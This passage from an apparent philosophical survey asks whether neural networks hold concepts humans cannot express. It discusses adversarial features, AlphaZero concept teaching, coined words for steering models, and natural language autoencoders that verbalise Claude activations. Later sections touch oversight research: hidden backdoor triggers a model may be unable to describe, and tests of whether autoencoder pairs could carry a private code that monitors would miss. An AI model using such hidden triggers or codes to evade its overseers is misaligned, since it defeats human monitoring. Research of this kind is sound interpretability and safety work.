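A language may have no single word for something but still be able to express it with a phrase. Russian has separate basic words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*), as Pierucci and colleagues mention, while English speakers use two words for each. Hofweber counts a property as inexpressible in a language only if no predicate in that language expresses it, however complex.

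A more serious gap occurs when a phrase exists but nobody could use it. The factor behind the deaths might be equivalent to a list of ten thousand combinations of symptoms, air pressures and flight paths. The list would express the factor in English, and a computer could check cases against the list. A person who read all of it might still not see what the cases had in common or be able to reason about them, whereas the machine could reuse the factor as easily as people reuse DISEASE.

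The most extreme possibility is a concept that no human language could express even if its speakers added new words. Hofweber gives reasons to doubt that such concepts exist. Ancient Greek had no expression for the property of tasting better than Diet Pepsi, and future languages will presumably express things that English can't. But if someone had put a glass of Diet Pepsi in front of an ancient Greek, he could have said "tasting better than this". Hofweber distinguishes what a language can express regardless of context, what its speakers can express in the contexts they actually encounter, and what they could express in any possible context. The Greeks were limited in the first two ways, but perhaps not in the third.

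"Being a quark" is a harder case because nobody can point at a quark. Hofweber suggests that physicists may have defined quarks through a theory, or as whatever causes certain effects on their instruments. Earlier speakers could in principle have done either with the words they had, given the theory or the instruments. His working hypothesis is that speakers of any human language could, in a suitable context, express whatever speakers of another can.

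The hypothesis leaves room for what Hofweber calls completely alien propositions, which no speaker of any language could express in any context. A machine might have one if it had a basic concept that people could neither define nor pick out by its effects. Hofweber sees little reason to believe that such concepts exist. His doubt is connected to his view that when we talk about "all properties", we are generalising only over what our own language can express. Someone who thinks that properties exist independently of language has less reason to share that doubt. Schindler (2021), in *Deflationary Theories of Properties and Their Ontology*, also raises a problem for how Hofweber's view deals with inexpressible properties.

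### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what networks do by finding the causal processes inside them, have their own reasons to care about missing concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, counts a coherent, reusable unit of information in a network as a concept whether or not people can describe it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define alien concepts more narrowly. Let C_M be the set of concepts that a machine understands, and C_H the set that its human interpreter understands. The machine's alien concepts, C_A, are some of those that the interpreter lacks:

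C_A ⊂ C_M \ C_H

A concept is in C_A only if it affects the machine's computation and humans fundamentally can't understand it. A concept that people could learn with effort or a good explanation is not alien in this sense, even if no existing language has an expression for it. The factor behind the deaths might therefore be alien content today without being an alien concept.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that networks with general intelligence have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. They call a more general version the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence in some "explanatory complexity class", given as much time as they need, along with notes, tools and concise explanations. In its weak form, they can understand most of it.

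Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument that the principle is true. They leave the complexity class undefined and invite other researchers to define it and then prove or refute the principle. They state the principle because mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if even the weak form is false. That makes the principle important, but it isn't evidence that it is true.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the possibility that some minds can explain anything comparable minds can with the fact that any universal computer can simulate any other. But simulating something is much easier than explaining it. With enough paper and time, a person could work through every multiplication in a network and still have no idea why it produced one answer rather than another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, the replacement of many observations by a short description that lets someone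 predict more of them. If a network worked by a rule with no short description, people could follow every step without understanding it.

The weak form could be true and still leave out something important. If "most" meant 95% of the variation in a network's behaviour, the other 5% could include the effects of an alien concept that mattered only in rare emergencies.

### More properties than descriptions

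Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument to try to show that inexpressible concepts are possible. They call a network's representations "xeno-representations" if no human concept adequately matches them. They treat any set of possible activations as a property, such as all those that a probe would classify as plural. A description is a finite string of symbols, so we can put all the descriptions in a numbered list, starting with the shortest. If there are infinitely many possible activations, the list can't cover every property.

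A version of Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows why. Let P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on be the properties that the descriptions pick out, in order, and choose a different activation z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on to go with each. Now consider the set

D = { zₙ : zₙ is not in Pₙ }

D differs from P₁, because exactly one of them contains z₁. It differs from P₂, because exactly one of them contains z₂, and so on for every other property on the list. So no description on the list picks out D.

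The formula does describe D, but only by referring to what every description in the original language picks out, which that language can't do without contradiction. An extended language can describe D, but it will have an undescribed set of its own. The argument therefore shows that no one language can describe every property, but it doesn't produce a property that every language fails to describe. Hofweber answers a similar argument, based on the infinitely many real numbers, by pointing out that "larger than that" can express a different property for each number the context supplies.

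The argument also applies to a thermostat. If its strip can bend by any amount within a range, there are infinitely many possible bends and more sets of bends than descriptions, yet the strip represents only temperature. Human brains also have more sets of possible states than there are descriptions, if we treat their voltages as continuous, but nobody concludes from this that people have concepts they could never explain to each other. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most sets of activations are arbitrary and represent nothing, and that only experiments can show which ones a network uses.

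They also accept that a real network has only finitely many possible activations, because it stores numbers with limited precision. If an activation consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, there are at most 2^65,536 possible activations, a number with 19,729 digits. We could in principle describe any property by listing the activations that have it, although most of the lists would be far too long to write down. The argument therefore no longer shows that any property is strictly indescribable, only that some properties take much longer to describe than others.

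Even that difference shrinks if we consider only properties that the network uses. A difference between activations can affect the output only through the later layers, so the weights of those layers and instructions for running them are enough to specify the property. All 124 million weights of GPT-2 small would take up about 250 megabytes at 16 bits each. That is much too long for a conversation, and it wouldn't show how the property relates to the world, but it is far shorter than a list of activations.

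### Capacity and content

A comparison that doesn't involve infinity also seems to favour the network. A text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can carry at most

100 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 1,560 bits

The activation has room for 65,536 bits, about 42 times as many as a paragraph of English. This difference in capacity does not by itself show that the paragraph could convey only a small fraction of what the activation represents.

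But these figures measure how many states the activation and the text could be in, not how much either represents. The last few bits of each number in the activation might vary without affecting what the network does. The weights are also fixed, so the text the model has read determines the activation. If the text is only 20 tokens long, the activation can carry at most 312 bits of information about it. The model would have to read about 4,200 tokens before the text could supply as many bits as the activation can hold.

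Even a small content can be alien. The data-mining system might signal the mysterious factor by turning on a red light. The light has only two states, so it carries at most one bit, but nobody could translate that bit into English.

### Designating a state and interpreting it

Researchers can also label an activation by the text the model has read. "The activation at layer 20 after the model reads this text" picks out exactly one list of numbers without describing what the list represents. Pierucci and colleagues call picking out a state *designation*, and saying in human concepts what it represents *interpretation*. Researchers can designate a state by its coordinates, its shape or a procedure that reliably finds it, then measure when it is active and change it to see what happens, all without an interpretation. Similarly, when Wilhelm Röntgen called his new rays "X" in 1895, he didn't know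 what they were, but he could find out which materials stopped them.

Inventing a word for a machine's concept doesn't necessarily help us understand it. Cappelen and Dever imagine that we stipulate that "gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". We could then truly say that the migrating birds are gloobish without knowing any more about them than before. They would rather match alien contents with similar human ones, or learn to use the alien contents ourselves.

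Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for states that researchers can find repeatedly and that affect the network's behaviour, but that they can interpret only weakly or inconsistently, whatever method they try. Such failures don't distinguish a concept that people could never understand from one that nobody has understood yet. Strange effects wouldn't show that a concept is beyond human understanding either. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a state that makes a model more likely to use the letter "a" in both the first and the fifteenth word of its answer. People can easily describe this concept, even though they have no use for it.

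One of their imagined examples is more promising. In it, a network has a state that is active when a character in a dialogue makes a deceptive promise, when a piece of music seems about to end and then doesn't, when an exception changes the meaning of a legal rule, and when a late branch in a computer program changes its result. "An expectation that has to be revised" describes all four cases, but the network might be tracking something more specific that people have never singled out.

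Pierucci and colleagues suspect that researchers have found mostly familiar concepts because they have mostly looked for them. Probes, for instance, learn from examples that someone has already labelled. This is a good reason not to treat the lack of alien concepts in past studies as strong evidence that none exist, though it isn't evidence that they do.

Designation can also turn into interpretation. If Hofweber is right about quarks, physicists could have started with "whatever causes these effects" and gradually built a theory that gave the word a richer meaning. Researchers might do the same with the state in the example by learning what activates it, what it leads to and how it relates to other states. Pierucci and colleagues reply that even a complete account of this kind need not amount to a translation. On an inferential role theory, such an account might come close to one. But describing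 a concept's role is different from having the concept. A zoologist can describe a pigeon's state for 38 pecks without being able to think with it. To have the network's concept, a person would need to recognise new examples without checking the network, and to draw conclusions from them.

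## Evidence of unfamiliar concepts in trained networks, and attempts to learn them

Trained networks respond to patterns that people had never noticed. It is less clear that they have concepts people lack, because a person can have a concept without knowing all the signs that it applies. A doctor who learns that white spots inside the cheek are an early sign of measles gains a new cue for a concept she already had.

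### Pictures with the wrong labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. A photograph of a dog may look the same to a person after the change, while the network classifies it as a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks make these mistakes because they respond to real patterns in photographs that people can't see. Many researchers had regarded the mistakes as a kind of malfunction.

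They defined a feature f as any rule that assigns a number to an image x. If there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* when it points towards the right label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is *robustly* useful when this remains true after the most damaging small change δ that an adversary may make to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

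The shape of a dog's ears is probably a robust feature, because any large change to it would be visible. A faint pattern spread across the whole picture can be useful without being robust.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs, cats and ships. They picked a random class for each photograph, changed the photograph slightly until a trained network put it in that class, and gave it that class as its new label. Most of the new labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing.

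In a stricter version, each class had a fixed replacement label. For example, all the dogs might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible features would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it must have relied on patterns that people don't notice. On a set of larger photographs, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the stricter one.

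*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) makes the result look less strange by arguing that the non-robust features depend on the same underlying patterns as the robust ones. If so, what looks like noise might contain traces of a cat's ears too faint for us to see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the non-robust features are useful in the way natural ones are. It argues that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Some adversarial examples don't use features of the data at all, but exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", and Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for them. So a network's mistake on an altered picture is not by itself a sign of an unfamiliar concept.

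Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that some of the patterns in adversarial examples may be artefacts, a third possibility besides bugs and features. When a photograph is taken towards the sun, for example, the interaction between light and the lens can produce a flare. The flare isn't part of the scene or a sign that the camera is broken, but someone who understands how it forms can use it to work out where the sun was. The patterns in adversarial examples might similarly come from the way networks process images and still carry information.

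Buckner connected this to an old problem about induction, which Goodman's "grue" illustrates. Every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as "green", but we expect the next one to be green. Likewise, a pattern that has helped a network with every photograph so far may be a poor guide to new ones. Buckner thought we need a theory of such artefacts to tell which of a network's inscrutable features scientists can rely on. The experiment shows that networks use patterns people can't see, but without such a theory it doesn't show that people have overlooked a category in the world.

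### Sex from photographs of the retina

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on retinal photographs from more than 280,000 patients, mainly to predict the risk of heart disease. The network also learned to tell men's eyes from women's. Given one photograph of each, it rated the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known that retinal photographs contain information about a patient's sex.

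The doctors had the concepts MALE and FEMALE, which the researchers had supplied as labels. They had missed only the cue, and people can describe part of it. In 2020 Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues measured visible features in these photographs, such as the angles of the blood vessels and the colour of the retina. A simple formula combining them scored 78% on the same kind of test. The rest of the cue may consist of many small differences that nobody has named.

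Whether the network has an unfamiliar concept depends partly on which theory of content is right. A state in one of its middle layers might respond to some pattern of vessels. On Millikan's theory, the state probably represents the patient's sex, because its correspondence to sex explains why the network's answers succeeded. On Neander's theory, it represents the pattern itself, for which humans may have no concept. On either theory, a classifier is a poor place to look for new categories, because people choose the categories it has to learn.

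### Convergence between networks

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks improve, their representations become more alike, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text, and that they are converging on a single statistical model of reality. If human thought reflects the same reality, we might expect few unfamiliar concepts in the most capable networks.

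One test of the hypothesis uses pictures paired with texts about them. For each picture, researchers find the ten other pictures whose activations in a vision model are closest to its own. They do the same for the matching text in a language model and count how many of the ten neighbours come from the same pairs. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would share 10/1,023 of their neighbours on average, or about 1%. This measure is *local*, while *global* measures compare the overall arrangement of all the activations.

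Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that global similarity measures tend to make large models look more alike than they are. One reason is width, because when each activation is a long list of numbers and there are few examples, even unrelated representations score well above zero. The other is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 24-layer models give 576.

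To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples so that pictures no longer went with their own texts, and computed the scores again. They repeated this many times to find a threshold τ that chance alone exceeds at most 5% of the time. If s is the original score and 1 is the highest possible, the corrected score is

s′ = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

A score of 0.30 looks respectable, but if τ is 0.25, the corrected score is only about 0.07.

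Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, a common global measure of similarity to the vision models rose with the ability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86, but this fell to 0.45 afterwards. For the measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models are therefore more similar to vision models in which things are neighbours, but there is little evidence that their overall arrangements converge. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

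The models also differ in how close they place the neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement across 204 pairs of models falls substantially as the test requires a closer match in degrees of similarity. Similarly, two people might agree on which towns are nearest to Paris but draw quite different maps of France.

Even the local agreement does not establish what the models represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* warns that apparent convergence may partly reflect chance correlations, which become more numerous as models grow. It recommends examining how models use their representations in particular tasks, since the same correlations are compatible with many different contents.

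### Agreement with people

Pierucci and colleagues point out that separately trained systems might converge on a distinction that matches no human concept. Adversarial examples are close to an actual case of this. A change that makes one network misclassify a picture often fools networks with other designs too, while people see nothing wrong with the picture. Ilyas and colleagues found that the designs that learned most from their mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. We would expect this if the networks had learned similar features that people don't use.

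The agreement between vision and language models is better evidence of some agreement with people, because language models learn from what people write. If a vision model and a language model both represent violins as similar to cellos, that agreement probably comes partly from human writing. But Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) caution in *Concept Alignment* that similar representations don't guarantee that a model uses human concepts in a human way. They mention a network that learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves in its training pictures. Two networks that both did this would agree with each other and, for most pictures of wolves, with people, but they would fail to recognise a wolf on grass.

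Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen rather than close by itself once machines surpass people, because those machines will by definition do things we don't know how to do. Their example is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which astonished expert commentators. But a machine can also outplay people by calculating further ahead with familiar concepts, as the early chess programs did. Superhuman play is therefore a reason to look for new concepts, but it doesn't show that there are any.

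### Bridging and integration

For contents that we can't translate, Cappelen and Dever suggest two other ways to understand a machine, which they call bridging and integration.

*Bridging* means finding a content of our own that corresponds to the machine's but isn't identical to it. Sometimes a similar content is enough. Frege thought that two people seldom attach exactly the same sense to a name, yet they can still use it to talk about what it names. Sometimes our content captures only part of the machine's, as a description captures only part of a painting. In harder cases we have to build the correspondence from what the content does. "Ouch!" expresses pain without stating anything, and no declarative sentence means the same. "I am in pain" is still a good counterpart, because someone who took every "ouch" as a report of pain would nearly always respond sensibly.

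To do this for a machine, we would need to know what role its contents play for it. Cappelen and Dever think our usual account, on which contents explain actions and help us judge whether someone is rational, is too closely tied to human life and needs to be more general. In practice, a rough counterpart among our own concepts may be good enough. If the data-mining system's red light warns of early death, a doctor deciding whom to examine can read it as "dangerous", although that word leaves out what the endangered patients have in common with the migrating birds.

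*Integration* means acquiring the machine's content ourselves. We could stipulate that "gloobish" means whatever feature the machine's red light signals, but Cappelen and Dever call this *semantic deference* rather than integration, because the word's meaning includes a reference to the machine.

They want *metasemantic deference*, in which our reliance on the machine fixes what the word means but is not part of the meaning. If the machine picks out a property P, "gloobish" simply means P. People often defer to each other this way. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but they mean elms when they say "elm" because they use the word as better-informed speakers do. If an engineer had wired the red light to detect rain, rain would have been gloobish under semantic deference, but not under metasemantic deference, because there "gloobish" means P however anyone might have wired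 the light.

Cappelen and Dever doubt that we can easily defer to a machine in this second way. Deferring to someone may involve respecting them and thinking they know more about the subject, and it is unclear whether a machine knows anything. Even if we can defer to it, the words in its language may not get their meaning through deference. If they get their meaning from causal contact with other users, we might acquire the words by working with the system for a while. But if their meaning depends on conventions of truthfulness, integration might be impossible, because a machine may not be able to take part in such conventions.

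A speaker who successfully defers to experts about elms still can't recognise one, but having the word can be a start towards learning the concept. Rane and colleagues describe a theory by the psychologist Susan Carey that children first learn some words as placeholders and gradually fill in their meaning. Someone who wanted to fill in the meaning of "gloobish" would need to see examples.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

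Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without human games or labels. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could still recover many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts people did not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

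AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining a network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones from the same search, on the assumption that some concept explained the preference. They represented the concept as a direction v in the network's activations. If the preferred line has more of the concept at every step t, then

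v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

where z⁺ₜ is the activation at that step in the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the activation in the worse one. When AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Many directions may satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which usually leaves most entries at zero.

The researchers tested which of the resulting directions were useful for teaching. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. In the examples they report, it improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The requirements at this stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

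Next they tested whether the concepts were novel. They collected activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction better from AlphaZero's positions. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The test is indirect because it shows only that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, and some player may still have thought of it.

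All four grandmasters had held world championship titles. In the first phase, each tried to find the best move in puzzles covering three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

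| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Performance improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept, because four people are a small sample and some puzzles may have been harder than others. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for odd moves. When the researchers taught a network, they checked for a general effect of this kind by training it on random positions, but they did no such check with the grandmasters.

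One example suggests what a grandmaster might have learned. In one position, the natural move puts White's bishop on a good square at once. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the same square. The advanced pawn weakens the protection of Black's king, which lets White sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster chose the natural move, but called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing its analysis. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in the first phase and two of four in the last.

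Strong players already knew how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen. Schut and colleagues say the novelty lay in combining such ideas in these positions. They suspect that people learn early which principles matter in which positions, such as getting the king to safety in the opening, whereas AlphaZero never learned these habits. So the grandmasters may have acquired a new concept, or they may have learned to use old concepts in unexpected places, which would not obviously amount to having a new one.

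The grandmasters also may not have learned the network's concept. Rane and colleagues cite Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing at more rabbits would not show which. Four chess positions are compatible with even more interpretations. Schut and colleagues found the concepts difficult to label without oversimplifying them, so a grandmaster could not check a guess against a definition.

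Some attempts to learn unfamiliar concepts failed. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues 2023), describes a concept that involves giving up a pawn to gain space on the board. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying this concept, but missed its move in another puzzle afterwards. In the final phase, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played a different one.

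If the grandmasters did learn new concepts, those concepts were not alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, which requires that people fundamentally can't understand them. The study was unlikely to find such concepts, because it selected concepts that could be taught to another network. It does suggest that people can learn some of what a network has learned before anyone has put it into words, since the grandmasters recognised some new cases without the machine's help.

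### Coined words

The grandmasters received no new words, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think people will need new words to understand machines. Without the word "house", we could still describe a house each time, but we couldn't easily go on to talk about houseboats and courthouses. New words also help people avoid assuming that a machine's concept is the same as ours. In 2017 OpenAI announced it had found a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would add a small M, for "machine", to the word "sentiment" when naming this unit's concept, because it probably differs from ours.

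In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google. For each word, they trained only the list of numbers that represents it at the network's input, and left the model's existing weights unchanged. The training data consisted of questions followed by "Give me a … answer", with the new word in place of the dots, and examples of suitable answers. They trained one word on single-sentence answers. Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the new word closed 98% of the gap between that length and the length of the examples. Across seven concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the examples.

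The researchers then asked Gemma for synonyms of the word they had coined for single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked the model for "a lack answer", without using the coined word, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training had not changed the model's other weights, so "lack" must already have had this effect, and the coined word only helped the researchers find it. "Lack" also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, whose median answer shrank from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms" because they look odd or unrelated to people but have a similar effect on a model.

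This lends some support to Cappelen and Dever's warning that a machine's English may not mean what ours does. But it isn't evidence of an unfamiliar concept, because the idea of a short answer is familiar. It also isn't clear that "lack" means "short" to these models. A person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing from it, and Gemma presumably doesn't take "a lack of water" to mean "short water". Evidence of a difference in meaning would have to show that the models treat the word unusually in many kinds of sentence.

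A model's account of a coined word is not always reliable. Gemma gave "solitary", "lone" and "isolated" as synonyms for a word that made it say "like" more often, probably because the researchers had started the word's training from the numbers for "single". They tested each account by substituting it for the coined word and checking whether the model behaved the same way. These three synonyms closed no more than 2% of the gap. Longer descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% on average across the seven concepts.

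One of their experiments came closer to a machine's own concept. They coined a word for answers to which Gemini, the stronger model, would assign a higher probability than to an ordinary answer. People can define this concept but could hardly recognise its instances by reading them. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the request contained the coined word, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. So people can use a word they coined to pass a concept from one machine to another, even if they understand the concept only by its definition, much as they would understand "gloobish" under semantic deference.

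In a later experiment, reported in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught the model Mistral 7B a coined word for answers suited to young schoolchildren. When they asked it to describe such answers, it occasionally made up words of its own, such as "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily", and it explained the second as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. They suspect that the model was trying to write the coined word and failed because its training had included that word only in questions, never in answers.

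## How much of a network's state can be put into English

Coining a word helps only when researchers already have a concept in mind, or at least some examples of it, and for most activations they have neither. Several groups have therefore trained language models to take an activation as input and describe it in English. One version of the method also measures how much of the activation the description preserves.

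### From an activation to a text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. The *verbaliser* turns an activation into a short text, and the *reconstructor* is trained to rebuild the activation from that text alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied the method to several Claude language models from their own company, Anthropic.

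Both members of the pair start as copies of the model under study. That model reads some text, and the researchers take its activation h at one token, usually at a layer about two thirds of the way through. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with h inserted where the numbers for one of the prompt's tokens would normally go, and writes four or five short snippets. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the snippets, and a simple learned formula converts its activation at the last token into a guess, ĥ. Training tries to make the average squared distance between the activation and the guess as small as possible:

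L = E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² ]

The researchers first scale every activation to a length of 1, so only its direction counts. The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, through small adjustments that would have brought its guess closer to the original activation. The verbaliser outputs words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts, so it learns by reinforcement. Training makes descriptions more likely if they led to better guesses.

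This loss doesn't require the text to be in English, let alone true. Unmodified copies of the model write nonsense when used as verbalisers, because they have never received an activation from a middle layer in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" where each passage broke off. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. In some early runs without this stage, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

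A penalty keeps the text readable during the rest of the training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes it as a measure of how far the verbaliser's next-token probabilities have moved from their values after the warm start. If gibberish helps the reconstructor, the penalty reduces the reward for writing it.

The score for the pair is the fraction of variance explained:

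FVE = 1 − E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² ] / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. The score is 0 for a pair that always outputs the average and 1 for a perfect pair. The warm start alone typically gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised the Claude autoencoders to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### What a score of 0.7 means

When the fraction of variance explained is 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average. The square root of 0.3 is about 0.55, so the typical distance between the guess and the activation is still more than half of what it would be without a description.

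A text can also score 0.7 without conveying 70% of the content. Suppose an activation had only two independent parts, one for the topic of a sentence, with a variance of 9, and one for whether the sentence contains "not", with a variance of 1. A text that gave the topic perfectly and omitted the second part would score 0.9, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether the sentence was "war has begun" or "war has not begun".

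The missing 0.3 might include concepts that English can't express, but a more ordinary explanation is that the verbaliser isn't very good. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, gave an open model problems such as "4 * 7 =". The verbaliser mostly wrote numbers like 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the answer was, yet a probe at the same position got the first digit right every time on problems of medium difficulty. The descriptions also identified a text's language with only about chance accuracy, until Chalnev trained another version on text in several languages, which raised the accuracy to around 80%. English has words for digits and languages, so this information was missing only because the verbaliser had failed to extract it.

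Anthropic's autoencoders also write short texts, of fewer than 500 tokens per activation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 500 tokens could carry at most about 7,800 bits, and fluent English carries far less. A summary tends to leave out details such as the number of characters in the current line, although English could state them. Some of the variation in an activation may be noise that does not affect later layers. The reconstructor may also decode a good description incorrectly, which lowers the score just as a bad description would.

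Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't put some of its information into words. Their example is a hidden trigger, something in the input that makes a model behave differently because someone trained it to. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other techniques can detect it, and even if the trigger is an ordinary phrase that any person could write down.

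An error would be better evidence of inexpressible content if it remained after researchers had allowed longer texts and trained stronger verbalisers, and if it affected the network's behaviour. So far, each doubling of the number of training steps has raised the score by about the same amount.

An autoencoder of this kind would probably fail to reveal an unfamiliar concept even if an activation contained one. The warm start trains the verbaliser to describe activations in terms that came from another language model, and the penalty discourages other terms. For something like the unknown factor behind the early deaths in Cappelen and Dever's story, it would probably produce the nearest familiar words.

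### Checking for a private code

A high score would mean little if the two models had developed a code in which "rabbit" stood for something other than rabbits. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their snippets and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

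Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached a similar result with a published autoencoder for a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. When a model from outside the autoencoder pair reworded a description, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% as far as it would have if the description had been swapped for one of a different activation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. However, about one rewording in twenty seriously damaged the reconstruction, and nothing in the wording showed which ones would.

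### The rabbit and the mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Earlier work had found that another Claude model represented possible rhymes before it began the second line. The autoencoder's description of the activation at the line break mentioned rabbits repeatedly, which suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning ahead too.

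To test this, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and carrots to cheese. The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them, Δ, to the model's own activation at the line break:

h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When it was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

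So the description picked up something the model used. But it also included a line about wearing a white jacket and painting in the summer, which wasn't in the prompt. Inventions like this are common, and didn't become rarer during training. For a passage about Korean history, for example, the verbaliser named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. It was right more often about general themes than about names and quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

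Anyone can check such claims by reading the passage, but claims about what the model is planning or trying to do are much harder to check.

### Picking out a state without explaining it

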